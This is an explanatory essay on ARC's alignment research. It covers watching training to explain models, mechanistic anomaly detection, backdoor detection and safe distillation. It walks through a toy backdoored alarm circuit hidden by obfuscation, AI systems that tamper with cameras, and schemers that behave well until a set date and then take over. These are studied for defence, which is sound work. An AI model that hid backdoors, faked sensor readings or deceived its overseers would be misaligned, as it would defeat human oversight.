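Seeing every step of training is also different from understanding it. Each step of a large training run changes billions of weights slightly, and a list of these changes is no easier to read than the final weights. ARC needs an algorithm that turns the record into a heuristic explanation, which is a formal but unproved argument for why a computation behaves as it does. Christiano set out a way to find one in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

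The explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish between different reasons for the same output. Christiano's example is a model that often predicts that a smiling human face will appear on camera. It might do so because it predicts that a person will stand in front of the camera, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera to show a picture of a face. The explanation does not need to be short or readable by people, so in that respect the goal is less ambitious than much of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

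Christiano assumes that researchers can first define "explanation" formally and build a verifier that scores proposed explanations. Finding an explanation then becomes a search problem with a measurable goal, much like training a model. His initial hope is that explanations are no larger than the models they explain. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, so one might hope to explain why it associates the words "happy" and "smile" with an argument of at most 175 billion parameters. That is far too long for a person to read, but an algorithm might find it during the model's training. Christiano considers three ways of searching.

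The simplest way to train a model is exhaustive search, which tries every possible model until one works. If a model takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million candidates. If its explanation takes 20 bits or fewer, there are also at most about a million possible explanations, so finding the explanation takes no longer than finding the model.

Local search is closer to real training. It starts with some model and repeatedly tries small random changes, keeping those that improve performance. The argument works here only if, given a good enough explanation of the model at any step *N*, explaining the model at step *N* + 1 requires changing that explanation no more than the model itself changed.

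To illustrate how much work this would save, suppose training makes 1,000 changes, each of which takes 10 bits to describe. Trying every possible change at each step takes 1,024 attempts, or about a million over the whole run. If each update to the explanation also fits in 10 bits, keeping the explanation up to date takes about another million. An inspector who arrives at the end and searches exhaustively for the complete 10,000-bit explanation would face 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates. The inspector cannot break the search into 1,000 easy stages, because the verifier would need the earlier models to check partial explanations, and those models are gone.

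Real networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates the direction of change in the weights that would most improve performance and moves a short distance that way, instead of trying changes at random. Christiano says that this is more complicated to analyse, and offers only his judgement that if the argument works for local search, it very plausibly works for gradient descent too. This is the weakest step in the argument, since the conclusion needs to hold for gradient descent.

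### When the explanation is larger than the model

Christiano then corrects the premise that explanations are smaller than models. His counterexample is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules decide whether each cell on a grid is alive or dead at the next step. The rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, but some regularity in how the cells behave might depend on the properties of a particular 250-cell pattern. An explanation can therefore be arbitrarily larger than the rules that generate the behaviour.

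The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses gliders, which are small groups of live cells that travel diagonally across the grid, to explain a correlation that ARC calls an A-B pattern. A naive calculation that ignores gliders predicts far too few A-B patterns. A simple argument that accounts for gliders raises the estimate to about 0.004 per cent per time step, which ARC describes as a massive increase, though still a rough figure.

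Learning the rules of the game would not reveal gliders, because gliders are not part of the rules. But gliders can only cause a noticeable correlation if they often arise by chance when the game runs on a large random grid. An algorithm that uses as much computation to look for explanations as the game uses to simulate random cells should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they appear in the game. The algorithm finds this explanation by searching while the model runs, rather than while the model learns.

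The corrected claim is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding *and running* the model. Christiano calls this the key conjecture and says only that it looks plausible and that he has not found a clear counterexample. The glider example supports it in a favourable case, where the pattern that explains the behaviour also turns up often by chance.

He also anticipates the complaint that ARC has only moved the hard part of alignment into finding explanations. He replies that a well-defined search problem would be progress even if the search proved intractable, because alignment researchers have often struggled even to define what they want. Other approaches to interpretability would also need much of the same work. For example, if a single neuron represented the model's belief that a person is in front of the camera, finding that neuron would be the hard part for any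 method.

### A toy circuit and its record

A small burglar alarm illustrates how a record of training helps. It has five inputs, each 0 or 1: *D* if the door opens, *W* if the window opens, *S* if the system is switched on, and *P* and *Q* for two buttons on the control panel. Suppose training builds the alarm's circuit in four steps, and an observer adds a line to an explanation of the circuit after each step.

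| Step | Circuit after the step | Line added to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *D* | It sounds when the door opens |
| 2 | *D* OR *W* | It also sounds when the window opens |
| 3 | (*D* OR *W*) AND *S* | It sounds only if the system is on |
| 4 | (*D* OR *W*) AND *S* AND NOT (*P* AND *Q*) | It stays silent if someone presses both buttons |

The fourth step adds a backdoor. Before it, the alarm sounds for 12 of the 32 possible combinations of inputs. Afterwards it sounds for nine, because pressing both buttons silences the other three. A final step then scrambles the circuit into an equivalent form:

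(*D* AND *S* AND NOT *P*) OR (*D* AND *S* AND NOT *Q*) OR (*W* AND *S* AND NOT *P*) OR (*W* AND *S* AND NOT *Q*)

The scrambled circuit has 11 gates if repeated parts share a gate, compared with five in the tidy one. None of the 11 computes *P* AND *Q*, so an inspector looking for a component that recognises the trigger will not find one. Each bracket in the formula describes a situation in which the alarm sounds, and no part of the formula describes one that silences it.

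This scrambling is weak, and a patient reader could undo it or test all 32 combinations. Neither method would work if a 128-bit code replaced the two buttons and proper obfuscation replaced the rewriting. The observer's explanation would still contain its fourth line. The observer could apply that explanation to the scrambled circuit by adding only that the last step changed the circuit's form but not its behaviour.

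The example is favorable to the method in two ways. Each step adds one distinct component, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. The tidy circuit also existed before the scrambled one, so the observer could have seen it, but training might produce something tangled from the start.

### If training finds the obfuscated circuit directly

Christiano addressed the second problem in a forum discussion of a companion post about whether an algorithm can always distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output. Benton, in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that this question has two versions. The first is whether each model has some efficient detector that identifies which mechanism the model used on a given input. The second is whether a single efficient algorithm can construct such a detector for any given model. Benton argued that ARC would need the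 general algorithm in practice, because knowing that a detector exists doesn't show how to build it.

Benton's page contains both the question and Christiano's answer. Christiano agreed with much of Benton's picture but thought the general algorithm was implausible as stated, because an algorithm that receives only the finished circuit cannot be expected to explain an obfuscated one. He argued that this is acceptable because, whenever gradient descent is able to discover an obfuscated circuit, it should be able to discover a way of undoing the obfuscation with no more effort.

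The alarm example suggests why this might be true. A search that tried circuits in order of size would reach the five-gate version long before the 11-gate version. In general, any process that finds a useful but tangled circuit has solved a hard search problem, and similar effort should be enough to find a tidier description of the same circuit. The cryptographic attacker is consistent with this, because it made its obfuscated backdoor from a readable program with the key in it rather than finding it by chance.

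Christiano therefore proposed a weaker goal. The general algorithm would receive the model and an advice string, which is extra information about the model's structure and should be no harder to learn than the model. He said this formulation was not exactly right, and he remained worried about the step from "a detector exists" to "training can find the advice needed to build it". His reply is a few sentences in a comment thread, where he asserts without proof that finding the advice is as easy as finding the model. But it explains how ARC can accept the impossibility theorem and still hope for a worst-case solution. The theorem does not cover a defender who develops an explanation of the model as the model is trained.

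### Circuits as the end of a training story

Researchers with other interests have reached a similar view of how to understand circuits. One discussion took place under *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum essay about a task that gradient-based learning cannot solve in polynomial time. The learner sees strings of bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd or even, and must work out which positions those are.

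The secret positions are hard to learn because finding only some of them doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose there are 20 positions and a model has found 19. On random strings, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the model's answer is right half the time, no better than random guessing. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and here there are none until the model has found all 20 positions.

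A commenter argued that if networks can only learn things they can reach through a series of useful stages, researchers should be able to understand each circuit as the endpoint of a training story, in which each step is a simple modification that makes the circuit a little more complex. The commenter thought this might make networks easier to interpret than if they could learn large pieces of structure at once. The essayist agreed, and saw a lot of evidence for it in both toy models and large language models.

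This supports the local-search version of Christiano's argument, which needs each change to the model to come with a small change to the explanation. It also fits Kaneko's finding that training fails to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. But the parity result covers one artificial task, and the author was unsure how far the proof's method would extend. The proof relies on a special property of parity functions, that any two of them are uncorrelated on random inputs. Learning in stages also doesn't guarantee that the stages are easy to recognise. A network may learn many things at once, with the changes for each spread across the same weights.

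### ARC's plan in 2026

By 2026, watching training had become the first stage of ARC's main plan. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author speaks personally and not for the whole organisation, describes a hoped-for process with four stages:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Convert this structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that estimates a model's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that unseen outputs resemble seen ones.
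3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will face, to estimate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make that estimate acceptably small.

The plan is meant to work even if nobody has seen the model do anything catastrophic. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that a model produced for unusual reasons, is an optional part of the plan.

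The essay gives obfuscation as the reason for the first stage. If a model's weights could be adversarially obfuscated, the author writes, standard mechanistic analysis would be "hopeless in the worst case". ARC's way around this is to note new structures as they form in the weights during training. According to the author, ARC believes monitoring training is necessary to create adversarially robust probes. A probe is a detector that reads a model's internal state, and an adversarially robust one keeps working when the model has been under pressure to evade it.

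The essay's claim that training access is "necessary" is stronger than ARC's 2024 statement that training information may be enough to help. Theorem 5.5 implies that an efficient detector that works on every possible circuit needs something besides the circuit, but it does not establish that this must be training access. Training access is necessary only if no other solution is available, such as a proof that ordinary training never produces severely obfuscated models. The essay states its claim as a belief and does not argue against the alternatives.

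The author also describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as hiding everything about an algorithm except its input-output behaviour. That description fits "virtual black box" obfuscation, a stronger standard that no general method can meet. The error doesn't affect the inference, because Theorem 5.5 needs only iO.

### An overseer that learns what the model learns

Watching training is also meant to solve a second problem, which would arise even without obfuscation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a simple plan in which developers build a catastrophe detector and train the model to minimise the detector's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe. If the model is smarter than the detector, it could find catastrophic outputs that the detector rates as safe, and training would then reward the model for producing them.

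ARC proposes an overseer that learns each fact when the model does. The essay on the 2026 plan calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive", meaning that it has the information the model has learned. Whenever the model learns something new, the monitoring process adds the same fact to the estimator's advice.

In one of the essay's examples, a model discovers that certain chemical compounds make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer. Nobody else knows about the second effect, and the model recommends the compounds. Human reviewers would see only the improvement to refrigerators and approve. An estimator whose advice had grown with the model's knowledge would account for the damage to the ozone layer, so its estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise. The advice should also grow to include rules of thumb the model learns, such as which moves in the board game Go suit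 a certain kind of position.

The author thinks it would be completely infeasible to extract all these facts from a finished model, but likely possible to extract them all from the training process. Cryptographic impossibility results support the first claim, at least for models built to resist inspection. The second claim depends on the conjecture that explanations are no harder to find than the behaviour they explain.

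Some people have asked the author whether this amounts to training a second, inherently honest model. The author calls that "very loosely correct". Developers would still have to train an ordinary neural network, chosen for performance, because the advice comes from watching that network learn. They would probably also deploy it, for economic reasons, after using the mechanistic version to align it.

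The essay connects this to another way of describing a model, which is to give a short program that would produce it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself, without any training data, so a program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines the entire network. Running this program is slow because it repeats the whole training process. The author suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but quicker to run. On this view, a record of training and a good description of the finished model might be closely related, though the author says that ARC does not fully understand the connection.

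The work on identifying structure is at an early stage. The author describes many of the ideas as half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. The author would consider good toy examples a major success and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag". Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is somewhat encouraged that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered by hand. He hopes that gradient descent can likewise be used to explain what gradient descent discovers, but puts the chance of this at less than 50 per cent.

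## Mechanistic anomaly detection: comparing a new output with the reasons learned in training

If ARC's plan for watching training succeeds, a developer will have an explanation of why a model behaves as it does on its training data. The developer can then compare each new output with that explanation and flag any that the model produced for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD).

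MAD looks for unusual reasoning, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs or outputs. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu gave the example of a model that has learned to add. If the model receives larger numbers than any in its training data and adds them by the same method, MAD should not raise an alarm, because only the input is new.

### The diamond in the vault

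*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) contains ARC's standard example. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the model predicts the same reassuring pictures for a plan that keeps the diamond safe and for one that lets a thief take it and feeds the cameras false images.

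The proposed defence has three steps:

1. Collect trusted data, meaning situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and the developers are confident that it really does.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear in these situations.
3. In deployment, whenever the model predicts that the diamond will appear, check whether π accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the case.

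π has to explain why millions of pixels form the specific pattern of a diamond, why the cameras show the diamond consistently from different angles, and why it stays in the same place from one moment to the next. If the model works by simulating physics, π might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same from frame to frame.

Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image still doesn't change, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The explanation π depends on the atoms staying where they were, and they did not. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the theft was an enormous disturbance that the thief engineered to leave the same arrangement behind.

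### Which reasons count as normal

Most behaviour has several causes, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which of them are normal. ARC proposes a cautious one. As an illustration, suppose that the diamond appears safe in the training data for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 80% |
| A locked door stops a thief | 19.99% |
| The cameras freeze on an old picture | 0.01% |

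The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for at most 0.1 per cent of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9 per cent might therefore be the full set of good ones. The developer flags a new case if at least one such set does not explain the output. If the cameras have frozen, the developer flags the case, because the other two reasons cover 99.99 per cent by themselves. If a locked door has stopped a thief, the developer accepts the case, because the other reasons cover only 80.01 per cent and every set that reaches 99.9 per cent must include the door.

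The rule fails when each good reason is rare. ARC imagines a behaviour with a billion equally common causes and a limit of one in a billion on how often bad causes occur. The developer could leave out any single cause and still explain enough of the behaviour, so every case would look suspicious. A smaller limit would solve this, but only if the developer can justify it.

### What each step needs to know about training

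The first step requires developers to know that nothing went wrong in the trusted examples. This is difficult if the model may already be able to fool the cameras. Xu suggested to Filan that developers might begin with the model before training, when its weights were random and it could not carry out any coherent plan. They could then ask whether the diamond stays on camera for the same reason under later versions of the model. Xu said this part of the problem was complicated and he did not fully understand it.

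For the second step, ARC wants an explanation that derives the model's predictions from its weights and inputs. In principle, such an explanation can be complete without mentioning training, because the weights determine everything the model does, whatever its history. ARC isn't looking for an explanation based on training, such as that the model predicts stable diamonds because its developers trained it to match reality, where diamonds are stable.

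The defender in Theorem 5.5 already has something similar to trusted data, because it can request as many ordinary inputs as it likes, with the circuit's outputs. If an efficient algorithm could use the finished circuit and these samples to find an explanation and check a new input against it, that algorithm would be a detection strategy of the kind the theorem rules out. MAD can therefore avoid this result only if the explanation draws on something besides the circuit and samples. ARC plans to get this by searching for the explanation during training.

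For example, an observer who watched the attacker build *f*\* would know that only the output on *x*\* comes from the stored bit rather than the pseudorandom function, and could flag *x*\* without knowing the right answer. However, the observer would also flag *x*\* in the intermediate circuit *g*, whose stored bit is correct, so a new mechanism does not always mean a bad output.

The third step uses the explanation, the weights and the new input, and needs no further knowledge of training.

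Some researchers use the name MAD for methods that don't use the training record. The defender in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) has the final weights and a trusted set of examples, but knows nothing about the training process or data. The method uses influence functions, which measure how far the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. Theorem 5.5 still applies to methods of this type. They may nevertheless work well on ordinary models, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that detectors based on internal features do so on some tasks.

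### Safe distillation

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC's researchers have also worked on a simpler task they call safe distillation. The developers have a trusted model, *T*, which reaches good answers slowly through long chains of reasoning. They train a second model, *U*, to give the same answers much faster, but *U* might be a schemer (a deceptively aligned model). The task is to build a detector that runs as fast as *U* and detects when *U* does something *T* would not have done.

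This gives "anomaly" an exact meaning. Without the speed limit the task would be trivial, because the developers could run *T* and compare the answers. A fast detector could plausibly exist, because *U* has learned to solve the same problems as *T* in the time available. The information needed to predict *T*'s answer should therefore be somewhere inside *U*, even when *U* gives a different one.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi doubts that anyone could extract it. Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of the agenda. The vague plan at the time was to match parts of *U* with parts of *T* that did the same job. Matolcsi gives a counterexample from chess, in which *T* is the minimax algorithm, which examines every possible continuation of the game, and *U* is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but it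 is hard to imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which part of the search. More realistic cases seem little better to Matolcsi, since *U* might answer in one step while *T* reasons at length, searches the web or consults people.

The chess case is a serious problem for the plan of matching parts, but less so for the task itself. A detector would only have to flag when *U* plays a worse move than the best one *U* could find, which does not require a model of minimax. Nobody has shown how to do this in general, and having *T* available does not obviously make it easier.

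### The Fermat test

MAD depends on the assumption that when a model can produce the same output by two different mechanisms, an efficient algorithm can determine which one the model used. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this assumption with an example from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick way to check whether a number *n* is prime. You pick a random whole number *x* smaller than *n* and divide *x<sup>n</sup>* by *n*. If the remainder is *x*, written *x<sup>n</sup>* = *x* (mod *n*), then *n* passes. Primes pass whatever *x* is, but most other numbers fail after a few tries. For example, 15 fails with *x* = 2, because 2<sup>15</sup> is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15.

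But 561 passes for every *x*, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. To see why, start with a fact about primes: if a prime *p* does not divide *x*, then *x*<sup>*p*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. All three of these numbers divide 560:

- 560 = 2 × 280
- 560 = 10 × 56
- 560 = 16 × 35

This means that *x*<sup>560</sup> is a power of *x*<sup>2</sup>, of *x*<sup>10</sup> and of *x*<sup>16</sup>, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17. Multiplying by *x* once more shows that *x*<sup>561</sup> leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by each of the three primes. (If one of the primes divides *x*, both remainders are 0.) Therefore *x*<sup>561</sup> also leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by the product of the primes, 561.

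A prime passes because its only prime factor is itself, so *p* − 1 and *n* − 1 are the same number. By contrast, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. Composite numbers that pass for every *x* are called Carmichael numbers. There are only seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

The rarity of Carmichael numbers offers little protection once someone searches for numbers that pass the Fermat test. Suppose an AI system looks for a number above 5 that ends in 5 and passes the test for every *x*. Every number ending in 5 is divisible by 5, so none above 5 is prime. The search will therefore return 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17 and a Carmichael number.

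ARC compares this with an AI system that searches for actions after which cameras show smiling people. Normally the cameras show smiling people because people are happy, just as numbers normally pass the test because they are prime. If tampering with the cameras is easier than making people happy, the search will find tampering. The model that predicts the camera images might be unable to tell the two apart, in which case even an honest model could not report the difference.

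### Telling primes from impostors

In this example, the Miller–Rabin test can distinguish the mechanisms. It uses the fact that if *n* is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are those that leave a remainder of 1 or −1. For *n* = 561 and *x* = 2, both 2<sup>560</sup> and 2<sup>280</sup> leave a remainder of 1, but 2<sup>140</sup> leaves a remainder of 67. Since 67 is neither 1 nor −1 but its square leaves a remainder of 1, 561 cannot be prime.

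Christiano, who wrote the post, knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. He still gave only about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, so failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence for it. Counterexamples are also hard to search for because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms".

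Another worry is that a good test might exist without anyone being able to find it. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a fast test that rejects Carmichael numbers, a discovery ARC dates to the 1970s. The better tests are somewhat more complicated, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive them from the Fermat test. Gradient descent might likewise learn a mechanism without learning how to recognise its false positives. Christiano thought it plausible that someone could find a short recipe for upgrading the Fermat test, such as specifying which parts of it to randomise. Finding one would make him more optimistic about the general claim, because he chose primality testing as the case that looked most hopeless.

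ARC takes these cases seriously even though they involve no obfuscation. The Fermat test is a few readable lines of arithmetic, and a complete record of how somebody wrote it would not contain a method for spotting Carmichael numbers. A defender could have the whole training record and a correct explanation that lists both reasons a number can pass, and still be unable to tell which reason applies to a given number. The training record addresses the problem in Theorem 5.5, where somebody has hidden information that existed when the circuit was built, but it may not help if the missing information never existed.

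### If some mechanisms cannot be told apart

Such a failure would affect much more than MAD. ARC notes that developers cannot train a model to report tampering honestly if no efficient algorithm can recognise tampering. Interpretability research would face the same limit, because understanding a model's computation would not provide an efficient test if none exists. ARC therefore suggests three other approaches, each relying on a further property of tampering.

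Developers could install so many independent sensors that falsifying all their readings would be harder than doing the task properly. AI systems could help design the sensors, and investigators could reject a plan if the recordings contained any unexplained oddity. Christiano is wary of this approach because a "sensor reading" may in practice be whatever ends up in a data centre's files, which a successful AI rebellion could rewrite. He also finds it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power when the most capable AI systems all want to tamper with the readings.

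A less demanding goal is to make the sensors good enough that nobody could fool them by accident. An AI system would then have to tamper with them deliberately, and the part of the system that proposes actions might contain evidence of the attempt, even if the part that predicts their results does not. But if a predictor can predict good sensor readings without distinguishing real success from tampering, a proposer might also be able to find plans that produce those readings without making the distinction.

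Christiano's remaining suggestion, which he describes as a vague catch-all, is based on the idea that it would be strange for an AI system to overthrow humanity without knowing that it was doing so. Researchers could try to define "knowing" formally, design methods that catch any tampering the system knows about, and monitor whether it understands its situation well enough for those methods to apply.

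### Harmless novelty

An algorithm that can distinguish every mechanism may also flag harmless ones. Suppose the trusted data contains no attempts to steal the diamond. If a thief then appears and the AI system invents a defence, the diamond will stay on camera for a new reason, and MAD will flag the defence as it would flag tampering. ARC recognised this problem in 2022 and called it more severe than occasional false alarms on familiar situations.

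In Matolcsi's example, a thief attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which the AI system shoots down with a swarm of its own. The diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. It is hard to say whether the diamond stayed there "for the usual reason". Others at ARC agreed that MAD based only on examples would wrongly flag such a case, but expected this to happen only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi feared constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a thief used a slightly different drill. Neither side could test its expectation without a working algorithm.

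In his interview with Filan, Xu described conditions under which false alarms would be manageable. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted examples, a mechanism that never appeared in those examples probably occurs in no more than about one in a million cases. People could inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to an approved list. But this limit applies to each mechanism separately, so many rare mechanisms could together still cause frequent alarms. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples would cover at most 0.1 per cent of them, and almost every new case would raise an alarm. The scheme therefore works only if models reuse a fairly small number of mechanisms, as the model that adds large numbers does, and if the world changes slowly. The second condition fails if the AI system has to deal with new threats.

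ARC's proposed solution uses two sensors, which in Xu's version are a camera that detects something shaped like a diamond and a scale that detects something of the right weight. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on a quarter of the time. Instead, both are on half the time, because the diamond causes both readings. ARC wants this common cause to count as the normal reason for the readings, so that the diamond must appear on camera "for the normal reason" but can be there "for any reason", as Xu puts it.

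Xu illustrated this with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops a thief. The fourth switches on the camera's signal, and the fifth switches on the scale's. An AI system that looks for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors will pull the last two, which costs a dollar less than building the wall but lets the thief take the diamond.

The proposed check looks for an incomplete explanation that accounts for each sensor separately but not for both being on together. The explanation can leave out any mechanism that is not needed to explain, say, 99.9 per cent of the model's behaviour in training. Separate faults in the camera and the scale almost never coincided in training, so the explanation can assume that they never do. For the plan that pulls the fourth and fifth levers, the explanation then accounts for each signal but not for the coincidence,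 and the developers flag the plan. For the wall, any explanation of either reading has to include the diamond. The explanation cannot leave out the link from the diamond to both sensors, because that link is essential for explaining the training data. The developers therefore accept the wall, although nobody has built one before.

Filan objected that tampering can also have a single cause, namely the AI system's goal of making both sensors show a diamond. Xu replied that the explanation would have to describe how the system affected each sensor, and that these steps would still be separate. He admitted that the area was confusing. The check depends on how finely an explanation divides events into mechanisms, which ARC has not specified.

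### The fragility of sensor tampering

A related idea is that tampering looks suspicious when it is only half finished. Suppose an AI system plans to loop old footage on two cameras while a thief takes the diamond. If it loops the footage on only one, that camera will show the diamond and the other an empty stand. If the system leaves a step out of an honest plan, such as locking the door, the thief may get the diamond, but both cameras will show that it is gone. Developers could therefore use a predictive model to work out what would happen if the system carried out only part of its plan, and reject the plan if any part led to contradictory pictures.

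Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but raises four difficulties:

- Nobody has worked out how to do it, and it has little apparent connection with ARC's explanations. Developers could delete actions at random without having an explanation at all.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion of them. This worries Matolcsi least, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing ones.
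- The AI system might hire people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. Removing part of the hiring plan would probably make the whole scheme fail or succeed, without producing contradictory pictures.
- The thief might be tampering too. If an honest AI system protects every camera, removing half of its actions leaves half of the cameras exposed. The pictures then contradict one another, and the developers reject an honest plan.

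To address the third difficulty, ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation of a hired team's success would include separate facts about how the team deceived each camera, and removing one of these should produce a contradiction. But explanations of honest plans also depend on many facts, such as the fact that gravity is constant, and Matolcsi could not tell what the cameras would show without that fact. ARC acknowledged that the fourth difficulty was a weak spot and had no solution to it when Matolcsi left.

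### A schemer's usual reason

Besides fake camera images, ARC wants to catch deceptively aligned models, which may not bother to deceive the cameras when they have an opportunity to act. In ARC's example, a model predicts videos, but its goal is to fill the world with as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that this is how to survive, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion, and its answers now vary with its strategy. ARC hopes that MAD could detect this change even though both kinds of answer use the same parts of the model.

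Matolcsi objects that the schemer may have been acting for the same reason throughout, which is to gain the most power in the long run. It was helpful in training because that served this goal, and it now betrays for the same reason. It may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case the betrayal would not be a wholly new kind of behaviour.

Two years earlier, Filan had put a similar case to Xu, in which a model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Each day it checks the date and acts accordingly, so its reasoning on day 50 is the same as on every other day. Xu answered that if training lasted 40 days, any explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to include that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned true. On day 50 the check returns false, so the explanation no longer applies.

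This answer works if the explanation includes the check, but an explanation that the model simply pursues power would also cover day 50. Developers could insist on detailed explanations and treat anything that never varied in training as part of the normal reason. But as Xu conceded, they would then flag a harmless model trained on data from before 2024 the first time a 2024 date appeared in its input. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a level of detail that would catch the betrayal without causing such false alarms.

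After a correct alarm, developers could shut the system down and retrain it on the case that caused the alarm. ARC notes that this may be inadequate if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge what the model should have done.

### Where MAD stands in 2026

An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false positives in MAD among the most serious objections, and said that MAD was useful mainly as a test of whether explanations were good enough to be applied. ARC has since moved further away from MAD. According to ARC's essay on its 2026 plan, nobody has turned MAD into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The author cannot explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.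 The essay also says that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a similar reason for the delay. He still believes that explanations would let developers train models according to the causes of what they observe, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. In the discussion below the essay, he describes a substitute that does not need a definition of "normal reason". Developers would use a mechanistic estimator to calculate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

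This would not catch a takeover so thorough that investigators would notice nothing. Developers could instead ask what an investigation would find if they shut down every AI system at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants but would be "far from bulletproof". To deal with the remaining cases, he says, researchers will eventually have to return to the philosophical problem of how to refer to the causes of their observations, not just the observations.

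## The case for defences that need no training record

ARC's plan depends on methods for finding explanations, which nobody has yet. A defender who needed only the finished model could do without these methods, and Theorem 5.5 doesn't rule out every such defence. The defender might spend more computation, use only simpler kinds of model, or repair the model's answers without looking for a backdoor. One can also accept the theorem but deny that ordinary training produces circuits like those in its proof.

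### Retraining copies and taking a vote

A defender with unlimited time can win the backdoor detection game by training fresh copies of the suspect model on its own outputs. Because a backdoor affects few inputs, a modest sample of outputs will probably include none that it changed. A copy trained on that sample should behave like the function before the backdoor was inserted, even on the trigger.

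The number of examples a copy needs depends on the flexibility of the class of functions, which learning theorists measure by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class gives exactly those outputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

For example, the functions that output 1 when a temperature lies between two limits have VC dimension 2. They shatter the pair 10 and 20 degrees, because a range can include both, neither, or either one alone. They can't shatter any three temperatures, because no range includes the lowest and the highest but leaves out the middle one. The locks in the earlier example, each of which opens for a single code, have VC dimension 1.

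Theorem 4.1 of Christiano and colleagues gives the best guarantee that a defender with unlimited time can achieve. For a class with VC dimension *d*, it is a winning probability of max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)), where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose *d* is 100 and ε is 1/100,000. The defender then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs and record the suspect model's output on each.
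2. Train a new copy on these examples, and use it to predict the output on the input in question.
3. Repeat this with fresh random inputs, say 2,000 times.
4. Reject if more than half of the copies disagree with the suspect model about the input in question.

If the suspect model has a backdoor, a copy's training examples might include an input on which the attacker changed the output. The chance of this is at most 20,000/100,000, or 20 per cent, so most copies train only on clean examples. With 2,000 copies, the chance that a quarter or more of them train on any such input is below one in 20,000.

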